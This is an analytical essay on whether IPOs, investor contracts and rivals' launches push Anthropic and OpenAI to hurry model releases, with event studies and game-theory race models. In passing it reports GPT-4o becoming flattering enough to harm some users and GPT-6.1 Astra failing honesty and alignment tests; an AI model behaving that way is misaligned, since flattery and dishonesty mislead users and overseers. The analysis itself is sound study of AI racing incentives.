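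OpenAI launched Astra two days later. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Six days later, Wang and colleagues reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic, ahead of its IPO, was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum. Some prospective investors had begun to question whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier to businesses. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of its deliberations. Anthropic declined to comment.

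Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, only four days after the report.

This sequence doesn't prove that the listing caused the launch. The report didn't name the model under discussion, though Opus 5.5 is the obvious candidate. Such a model can't be built and tested in four days, so most of the work must have been complete, and the sources were probably describing a choice about when to release a nearly finished product. Anthropic might have launched it that week anyway. Even if Anthropic did bring the date forward, it might have done so because of Astra, with or without an IPO. The sources didn't give the launch date Anthropic had planned before Astra appeared or say whether its testers lost any days when the plan changed, and both facts would be needed to settle the question.

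The report also contains evidence of a different pressure from investors. Rising interest rates had made them more concerned about when Anthropic would become properly profitable, and people familiar with the company's thinking said it was weighing investment in new models against better profits. Training a frontier model is expensive, so shareholders who want profits sooner may prefer that the company train fewer.

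Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading the next day. It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell below $83 on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the following day (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). By 3 December they had recovered to close at $121.04 (finanzen.at, 2026, *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?*).

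Commentators offered many reasons for the fall, including the cost of data centres and competition from cheaper models. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. The share price swung so much in the first two weeks that a manager would have found it hard to use it to judge what investors thought about any one decision.

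Amodei promised on the day of the debut that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. The promise was easy to make while the shares were soaring and before the company had faced the routine of a listed business. Insiders can sell more of their shares at dates that depend partly on earnings announcements, which gives them a personal interest in good news, such as a well-received model, shortly before those dates. The company didn't have this pressure before November, though no source reports that anyone at Anthropic has moved a launch because of it.

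### OpenAI postpones its own listing

OpenAI had also filed paperwork for an IPO. On 12 September Sam Altman told Fortune that the company would not list in 2026, because events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to list.

*The Economist*, in an analysis carried by Hindustan Times, doubted that safety was the whole explanation. OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready to list until the following year, and the magazine took Altman's remark as a cheeky dig at Anthropic, which was about to list. Yeni Şafak gives another motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's listing first. These explanations could all be true, since a company that isn't ready to list loses nothing by citing safety as its reason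 for waiting.

The postponement removed one date by which OpenAI might have wanted an impressive new model. Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic, with its listing still ahead, launched Opus 5.5. This is consistent with an approaching IPO encouraging releases, but the comparison includes only two companies, and they differed in more important ways. The Hugging Face attack and the safety concerns about GPT-6.1 could explain OpenAI's decision on their own.

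### Contracts that name AGI

Some of OpenAI's investors have written AGI into their contracts. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. A later agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test.

The original clause gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable system by declaring it to be AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute such a declaration. The effect on launch dates is less clear, because OpenAI's board could have made the declaration about a system that no customer had used. The clause therefore created more pressure over what to call a model than over when to release it. The profit test would have made sales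 relevant to the declaration, since it is hard to argue that a system can earn $100 billion before it is on the market.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised these terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so OpenAI had much less to gain from an early declaration. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies made AGI matter even less to the contract by having the revenue payments run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes. In the October deal OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which added a large fixed bill of the kind that Anthropic has.

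Investors can also make the timing of their payments depend on AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion up front and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that an IPO or the achievement of AGI could satisfy those conditions. If so, Altman delayed one way of meeting them when he postponed the listing.

Investors have made funding depend on deadlines before. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI but could cut the amount sharply if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, but it had other reasons to restructure, so SoftBank's condition may not have decided the date. Changing a company's legal form is very different from releasing a model, but an investor could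 also set a deadline for a release. There is no public evidence of a contract that requires OpenAI or Anthropic to release a particular model by a particular day.

### What market prices reveal

If investors reward launches and punish delays, their reactions should be visible in stock prices. Economists test for this with event studies, which compare prices just before and just after an announcement. The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time.

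Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used this approach in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Bonds may seem a strange place to look for views about AI, but standard theory links interest rates to how people see the future. In its simplest form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg

where g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and ρ is impatience, which includes the chance of not being alive to enjoy one's savings. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, the rate rises by three percentage points. People who fear that AI will kill them also have less reason to save, which raises ρ. So if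 a new model convinced investors that AGI was close, long-term rates should go up whether they expected it to bring abundance or disaster.

Andrews and Farboodi found instead that long-term yields typically fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth, or came to think both extreme outcomes less likely. Greater uncertainty could also push rates down, because people save more when they are unsure about the future, but Andrews and Farboodi concluded that it did not appear to explain the result.

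The releases may have fallen short of what investors already expected. The study covers few releases, from a period when models were far weaker than today's, and bond buyers as a group may think very differently from the funds that finance AI companies. It also measures how markets responded after a launch, whereas the pressure to deploy depends on what executives believe beforehand. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that investors across the market see each new model as a sign that AGI is near.

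On 30 November, news came that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the model will presumably arrive later too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. This is a more direct test of whether investors want new models as fast as possible, because those who did should have sold.

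The shares also joined a major MSCI stock index at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that follow the index to buy them, and an analyst's estimate of faster sales growth was circulating. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), also from aktiencheck.de, suggests that investors may have expected a cautious company to fare better with regulators, but says outsiders can't tell what drove the rise. Investors may have disliked the delay and bought for other reasons. The episode shows only that a company can announce a delay of at least six weeks for safety reasons without its share price falling that day.

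### Accidents and cash reserves

Investors also have reasons to want careful testing, because a serious accident could cost shareholders money through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief AI adviser, has said that Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits" if its researchers' warnings come true. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Even a minor failure can be expensive. Alphabet's shares fell in 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in an advertisement.

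This discipline weakens as the potential accident gets worse. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so beyond a certain point any further harm falls on other people. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, however likely it is. Investors have good financial reason to demand tests for faults that might embarrass or bankrupt the company, but less reason to care about the extreme dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

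Cash reserves are a more solid protection, because a company with savings can afford to wait. At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised. The IPO brought in about $79 billion more, before the banks running it bought extra shares. Together that is over $210 billion, less what Anthropic has spent since June.

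A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford to delay a model by six weeks. Its run rate at the end of October was an estimated $81 billion, or about $9.3 billion every six weeks. If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.9 billion in revenue, less than 1% of its reserves. The one-fifth increase is a made-up figure, and the true cost would be higher if customers left for a rival and didn't return, but the company could afford even several times that amount. Its coming bills are much larger. At $103 billion a year for the five largest computing deals, the reserves would last about two years with no other income.

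Anthropic can easily afford to delay a model by some weeks, but it would struggle if its sales stopped growing for a year or two. A company with less money and similar commitments would have less room to delay. Investors' high expectations of AI help create the pressure to release models, but they are also largely why Anthropic has the reserves to resist that pressure.

How much a company loses by delaying a release depends on whether its competitors delay too. *The Economist* argued that an industry-wide slowdown would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, because its models are already more than capable enough for most business customers. Those customers would have nothing better to switch to if every developer waited, but they would if Anthropic waited alone. Anthropic's investors were already worrying about Astra two weeks after OpenAI released it.

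## How a competitor's announcement moves a launch date

Astra could unsettle Anthropic's investors within two weeks because customers already had it and could compare it with Claude. A rival's launch puts sudden pressure on a company, unlike the steady pressure of a long-term server contract.

A company may reconsider its launch date when a rival releases a model or people hear that it is about to. Once the model is out, customers try it, benchmark tables compare it with older ones, and the company's own staff test it on their work. If it is clearly better, the company's leaders move people and computing power to the product that now looks weakest, and they may bring a launch forward. They may also delay a launch, because a model that would have led the field a month earlier can now look ordinary.

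How an earlier launch affects safety depends on how much testing remains. Suppose a company moves a launch from 20 December to 9 December. If its safety testers finished on 1 December, the company loses time for marketing, server preparation and final polish, but the safety evidence is unchanged. If the testers had planned to work until 18 December, they lose nine days. OpenAI employees later complained about this kind of lost testing time with GPT-4o. Outsiders can't tell from the launch date alone whether testing was cut short.

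Outsiders rarely see the original launch date. Executives know it but have good reason to deny that a rival's announcement led them to change it. Unnamed employees may be franker, but they may know only part of the plan or have lost an argument about it.

### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had strong language models but had not opened a chatbot to the general public. Within weeks the press was reporting a "code red" at Google, an emergency in which staff put other work aside. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, attributes the code red to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

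Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. On 8 February, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

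Google very probably hurried the announcement, since it is unlikely to have picked the day before a competitor's event by accident. But only selected testers got Bard that day, and the public had to wait until 21 March, when Google opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain. A company can therefore change the date of an announcement without changing the release date by the same amount. The mistake in the advertisement shows that nobody had checked a fact about astronomy, but it is weak evidence of how thoroughly Google had tested Bard for harmful behaviour.

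Google's share price may have fallen because of the error, or because investors decided that Microsoft had the better product. Either way, Google's quick response to a rival did not reassure them.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that anyone can download. The same day, Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

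A week later, Sam Altman praised DeepSeek's R1 in a post and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. "We will pull up some releases," he added, without naming a model or a date. Business Standard reproduced the post in *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025).

Altman's post about DeepSeek is unusually direct evidence, because in it the head of a company publicly said he would bring launches forward. It is much harder to find a launch that he moved. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already shown to the public, but the full version did not come out until April. A smaller version, o3-mini, came out four days after the post, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 was released, that o3-mini was final, that outside safety researchers had tested it and that OpenAI would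 ship it in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later.

Altman may have had other products in mind. He may also have been writing partly for investors, since Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in value that day as the market reacted to DeepSeek's results. A promise to speed up is easy to make, and nobody can check it without knowing the old schedule.

DeepSeek also gave OpenAI a reason to release models more slowly. According to The Hill, OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly "distilled" OpenAI's models by training a new model on their answers. If rivals can copy a model once they can query it, every early release helps them catch up.

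### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

The best-documented case of a company responding to a rival is OpenAI's in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and the model had topped several public rankings. On 1 December, Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red".

OpenAI did not publish the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relied on people familiar with it, who described a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and a delay to other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists a personal assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. It also reports that OpenAI ranks urgency from yellow through orange to red, and had earlier declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality.

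Executives who spoke on the record made the episode sound more routine. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called such alerts a standard way for businesses to sharpen their focus (Fortune, 2025), but acknowledged that this one mattered because OpenAI had taken on so many people and projects. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red several times before (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

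Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) listed Wall Street and ChatGPT's users alongside Google as causes of the code red. Whether or not Google was the only cause, the code red delayed more products than anyone has claimed it sped up.

OpenAI may have hurried the release of GPT-5.2. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a 5 December report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved the planned release from later in the month to 9 December. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

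OpenAI's executives rejected this account at a press briefing that day. Fidji Simo, the head of applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Max Schwarzer, who led the team that handled the later stages of training, told VentureBeat and other reporters, "This specific week we talked about many months ago." A spokesperson added that the code red concerned ChatGPT as a product and was not solely about developing or releasing models.

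The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the memo of 1 December, according to Search Engine Land, Altman told staff that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week. If he meant GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already settled on the week of 8 December when he declared the code red, which supports what Simo said. But Gemini 3 had come out 13 days before the memo, and OpenAI could have moved the date in that time. It may also have discussed that week months earlier, let the date slip and then gone back to it. The executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). A dated plan from before 18 November would settle the matter, but none is public.

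The evidence that the model was nearly finished is better. OpenAI said that customers such as the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion had tried it for "several weeks", and Kahn infers from this that OpenAI completed it before the code red. That seems right, with some reservations. GPT-5.2 launched only 23 days after Gemini 3, so the customers' access may have begun after Google's release. They may also have had an earlier checkpoint. And they were judging whether the model was useful for their work, which is no substitute for safety testing.

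Some reports said employees had asked for more time before the launch. Kahn, Axios and VentureBeat don't mention such a request in their accounts of the briefing, although Simo did deny that OpenAI had rushed the release. If employees did ask, it matters whether they wanted time to improve the model's quality, such as how well it writes code, or to finish testing it for dangerous abilities, because only the second would be a complaint about safety.

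Simo also said that GPT-5.2 was better than its predecessors on "pretty much every dimension of safety". The system card supports this for one version of the model but not the other. OpenAI scored both on how reliably they avoid forbidden replies in 11 categories, using deliberately difficult cases. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length, beat its predecessor in ten categories and matched its perfect score in the other. The faster GPT-5.2 Instant did better than its predecessor in five and worse in five. Its score on hateful content fell from 0.897 to 0.802, and on harassment from 0.836 to 0.770.

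OpenAI says both versions are generally on par with or better than GPT-5.1 and warns that scores vary somewhat between runs. A company in less of a hurry might have spent some weeks on the weaker categories, or it might have accepted the same scores in exchange for large gains on mental health, where Instant rose from 0.883 to 0.995. We can't tell which from the table, because it doesn't include how long anyone spent getting these results.

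In the same week, OpenAI let another date slip for safety reasons, postponing ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults. Even during a code red, the company was evidently willing to miss a promised date.

The memo may have affected safety apart from any effect on testing time. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", such as one-click ratings of answers. An earlier shift towards this kind of feedback had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' mental health. Altman reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the problem. Even so, a rival's launch had led the company to change what it rewarded its models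 for, and it could have done that while giving testers all the time they wanted.

Expectations of AGI seem to have played little part in the code red. Schechner and colleagues describe it as Altman choosing popularity with consumers over ambitious research in a dispute within OpenAI. They write that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to stop for eight weeks, and that the company might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, summarises the same reporting more strongly, as an order to pause work on AGI. He also repeats the Journal's explanation that a less popular ChatGPT might not earn enough to pay for the $1.4 trillion of deals OpenAI had signed. Hopes for AGI may still have had an indirect effect through those deals.

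Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). Leaders who change a schedule within two weeks of a rival's launch do so when they know least about how many customers will leave.

### Fable 5.1 and Astra

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's main worry was Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps and "fell behind where we wanted to be" in research. The company began to wind down side projects, this time including Sora.

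Anthropic released its updated models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on the day OpenAI announced that Astra was coming, two days before Astra's release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* notes that each company presented its model as the best in the world.

Neither Asianet Newsable nor Axios reports that either company moved its launch, though the closeness of the dates looks like a reaction. As with Opus 5.5, the models must have been almost finished, so either company could at most have chosen its launch day in response to the other. OpenAI certainly had a motive. According to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, the Financial Times saw Astra as an attempt to show that OpenAI had regained the technical lead. The same report says OpenAI needed more computing power before it could offer Astra widely, by the company's own account, which limited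 its choice of date. If Anthropic's plans led OpenAI to launch earlier at all, they did so after OpenAI's own safety problems had delayed parts of the release.

Competition was easier to see in the safeguards. Besides the cut in medical and biological interventions, Anthropic said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also introduced a way to monitor business customers for misuse without storing their data, which Axios found very similar to a system OpenAI had recently previewed. OpenAI warned its customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Customers who dislike refusals can switch to a competitor, which gives a company a commercial reason to relax its safeguards regardless of when it launches. However, more accurate filters would also interrupt customers less.

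Mint cites figures from the expense-management company Ramp showing that Astra soon took about 13% of business spending on AI, against about 8% for Claude Fable. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI because Anthropic also sells other models. Opus 5.5 came out 19 days after Astra, again with no reported change of date.

OpenAI did not respond with a launch of its own. It abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra that month after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

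### A rumour and a mathematics problem

A company can change what it works on before a rival releases anything. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its latest internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI began the experiment after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one, according to a Wall Street Journal article that ran in Hindustan Times as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The article states this motive as fact and doesn't attribute it to anyone at OpenAI.

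This case involved an internal model and didn't move a launch date, but it fits a race towards AGI better than the GPT-5.2 episode does. Few customers will switch chatbots over a proof, but researchers who think AI will soon outdo people at science would see one as a sign of who is ahead. According to the Journal, the mood inside OpenAI was one of victory in a commercial race to build AI tools smarter than humans.

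A company also can't test a rumoured result that exists only in strangers' posts, so it must either ignore the rumour or act as if it were true. Once a rival releases a model, the company can test it and may find, as Altman did with Gemini 3, that the threat is smaller than it looked.

### How often the lead changes

Companies have had more and more occasions to react to a competitor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

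The top-ranked AI model changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

These figures measure how long each model leads. Epoch counts a change of lead even when OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, so the typical company stays in front for longer than seven weeks. The index also excludes price, speed and customers' habits, which may be why PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead lasts much longer.

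When leads are short, each week of delay uses up a larger share of the lead. A company that expects to lead for seven weeks and waits for four, while its rival's date stays the same, gives up more than half of its lead. The same delay would have used up about 8% of GPT-4's year in the lead. But a seven-week lead is also worth less to begin with, and a company that loses it can expect another chance soon. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize is and whether only one company can win it, and theorists have built models of races to study that question.

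Frequent changes in which company has the best model don't show that companies are reacting to one another, because companies that ignored their competitors and released models on fixed schedules would also overtake each other often.

### Do launches cluster?

If rivals' announcements move launch dates, launches should fall close together more often than expected from chance alone. To test this, a researcher needs to know how often that would happen by chance.

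The simplest assumption is that a rival's launches are equally likely on any day. If they come every g days on average, the probability that at least one falls within a window of w days is

P = 1 − e^(−w/g)

Rival companies' launches can fall close together by chance. If a rival launches something every 60 days, any given launch by another company has about an 8% chance of falling within two days of one of the rival's, because that window covers five of every 60 days. A company that also launches every 60 days will make about 12 launches in two years, so it should expect roughly one to fall that close to the rival's by luck alone. With four such rivals, the chance for any single launch rises to 28%. The two days between Fable 5.1 and Astra are therefore weak evidence that one launch affected the timing of the other.

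Real launches are not spread evenly, because companies avoid weekends and holidays, plan around conferences and rarely release two big models in the same week. A better test keeps the actual gaps between each company's launches and shifts that company's whole calendar forwards or backwards by a random number of days. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and checks how often the shifted calendars contain at least as many close pairs of launches as the real ones. She has to decide in advance what counts as a launch and how close two launches must be to count as a pair, since otherwise she could try different definitions until a pattern appeared.

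To find out who reacts to whom, she could use a model in which each launch by a rival temporarily raises the company's own launch rate:

λ(t) = μ + α Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the company's launch rate on day t, μ is its usual rate, and the sum runs over the dates tᵢ of the rival's earlier launches. The rate jumps by α right after each of those launches, and β sets how quickly the jump fades. If α is zero, the rival's launches have no effect. If α equals the usual rate of one launch per 60 days and β is 0.1, the effect halves in about a week, and the company makes about one extra launch for every six by its rival. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in a few dozen launches.

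Such tests could use the release dates in Epoch's table. Its count of changes in the lead isn't enough to answer the question, because it omits every launch that didn't reach first place.

A positive result could mislead because two companies might launch together after new chips reached both in the same month. A company might also act before its rival does, as Google seems to have done when it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, and the analysis would then wrongly count Microsoft as the one responding. A negative result could mislead too, because some companies may avoid a rival's launch day to get more press attention, which would hide other cases where they had hurried.

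None of these tests would show whether a company had cut its safety testing, which release dates don't record.

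## Models and experiments on racing for a near prize

Game theorists model a race by assuming what each competitor wants and knows, then working out how careful it would be. These models don't use release dates and can't prove what OpenAI or Anthropic did, but they help show which beliefs would lead a company to cut corners, and whether a belief that AGI is near is one of them.

### What rivals know about each other

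In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first true AI, which they assumed would transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus q, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

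A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth qe. But the team has also made its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

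q = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because when teams differ widely in capability, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and public information, where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for four example races:

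| Race | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing. A team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has to plan for an average race. It has a fair chance of winning such a race, so it has something to lose from a dangerous AI. Once it learns that it is weak, it loses little by taking risks, because its own precautions matter only if it wins.

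When all capabilities are public, the leader also knows how close the runner-up is. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so the most it can expect from winning is q − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth q(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up still prefers to give up:

q = Δ/e

With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. When the lead is close to zero, the leader takes almost no precautions.

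Public information is sometimes safer than private, as in the last row of the table, where skimping on safety helps a lot and enmity is moderate. If capability matters enough, extra teams can make the private-information version slightly safer, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

AI companies are now closest to the public version, because they can test each other's released models and read the same benchmark tables. They know much less about each other's unreleased models, and nobody knows how hard AGI will be to build. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI left researchers effectively unaware of their own capability. They also don't treat secrecy as an obvious remedy, because it can make it harder for rivals to trust each other. The dangerous information in their model is about capability, so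 the model gives no reason to think that companies would take more risks if they published more about their safety testing.

The model doesn't include time, however. Teams choose how careful to be only once, and then one of them wins, so the model can't show whether they would be more careful if the prize were ten years away.

### Near and distant prizes

The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the distance to the prize. Two teams race to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, which takes W rounds of development at the safe pace and brings a prize B. Until then, they share a smaller benefit b each round from the products they already sell. A safe team pays a cost c every round. An unsafe team avoids that cost and works s times as fast, finishing in W/s rounds, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

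Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams that tended to copy whoever was doing well, rather than calculate the best choice, and watched which behaviour spread. A team could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move.

The prize counts as near when B/W, its value per round of safe work, is much larger than b, the value of the products per round. In one of the paper's examples, B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the products only 4. With a prize that near, the products matter so little that the calculations can leave them out.

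Two safe teams share the prize after W rounds, which gives each an average of B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams get there sooner and average sB/2W, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The teams are jointly better off being safe if

B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether they will actually be safe is another matter. A safe team earns B/2W against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one, which reaches the prize first. An unsafe team can expect (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and (1 − p)sB/2W against another unsafe one. If a team thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should choose safety only if

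B/2W > 3(1 − p)sB/2W, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When safe behaviour passes this test, game theorists call it risk-dominant, and it spreads through the simulated population more easily than unsafe behaviour does.

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the teams are better off taking the risk, even as a group. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that they choose to be safe without regulation. In between, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, they would all do better by being safe, but competition makes them unsafe. With five teams, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

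Take a disaster probability of 0.6, in the middle of the zone, and let the whole prize be worth 100 per round of safe work. Each team's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

A team expects more from being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both teams would prefer 50 each to 30 each. But at the upper end of the zone, with a disaster probability of 0.7, an unsafe team expects only 45 against a safe rival. A team that was sure its rival would be safe would therefore stay safe too, and only doubt would make it unsafe. The incentive changes at a disaster probability of 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Above that level, a promise to be careful might be enough if rivals believed it, but below it each team would gain by breaking the promise, so someone would have to enforce it. Company heads who call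 for the industry to slow down together could be in either position.

When W is very large, the prize is too distant to matter and the teams live on their products. The paper's example has a million rounds, which makes the same prize worth 0.01 per round. If an inspector catches an unsafe team with probability d in each round, the teams are jointly better off being safe when

p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − d²)).

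With b = 4 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.5 without inspections and 0.33 if the inspector catches half of all unsafe rounds. The threshold now depends on the chance of detection instead of speed. A team that is caught loses the round's product income, which is most of what it has in a long race but trivial compared with a near prize. This suggests that fines based on current sales would have little effect on a company that believed it was about to win something far bigger.

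Starting safe and then copying the rival also works better in a long race. Against an unsafe rival, a team that does this has one slow round, which is enough to lose when the prize is near but makes almost no difference in a long race.

Han and colleagues also argue that the dilemma can reverse when the prize is distant, so that teams are more careful than is good for them and governments should encourage risk. Without inspections, the copying strategy beats unsafe behaviour once p is above 0.25, well below the joint threshold of 0.5. But in their payoff table they assign the copying team no risk of disaster, even in rounds when it copies an unsafe rival. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would also rise to 0.5, closing the gap. The case for encouraging risk therefore depends heavily on this questionable assumption.

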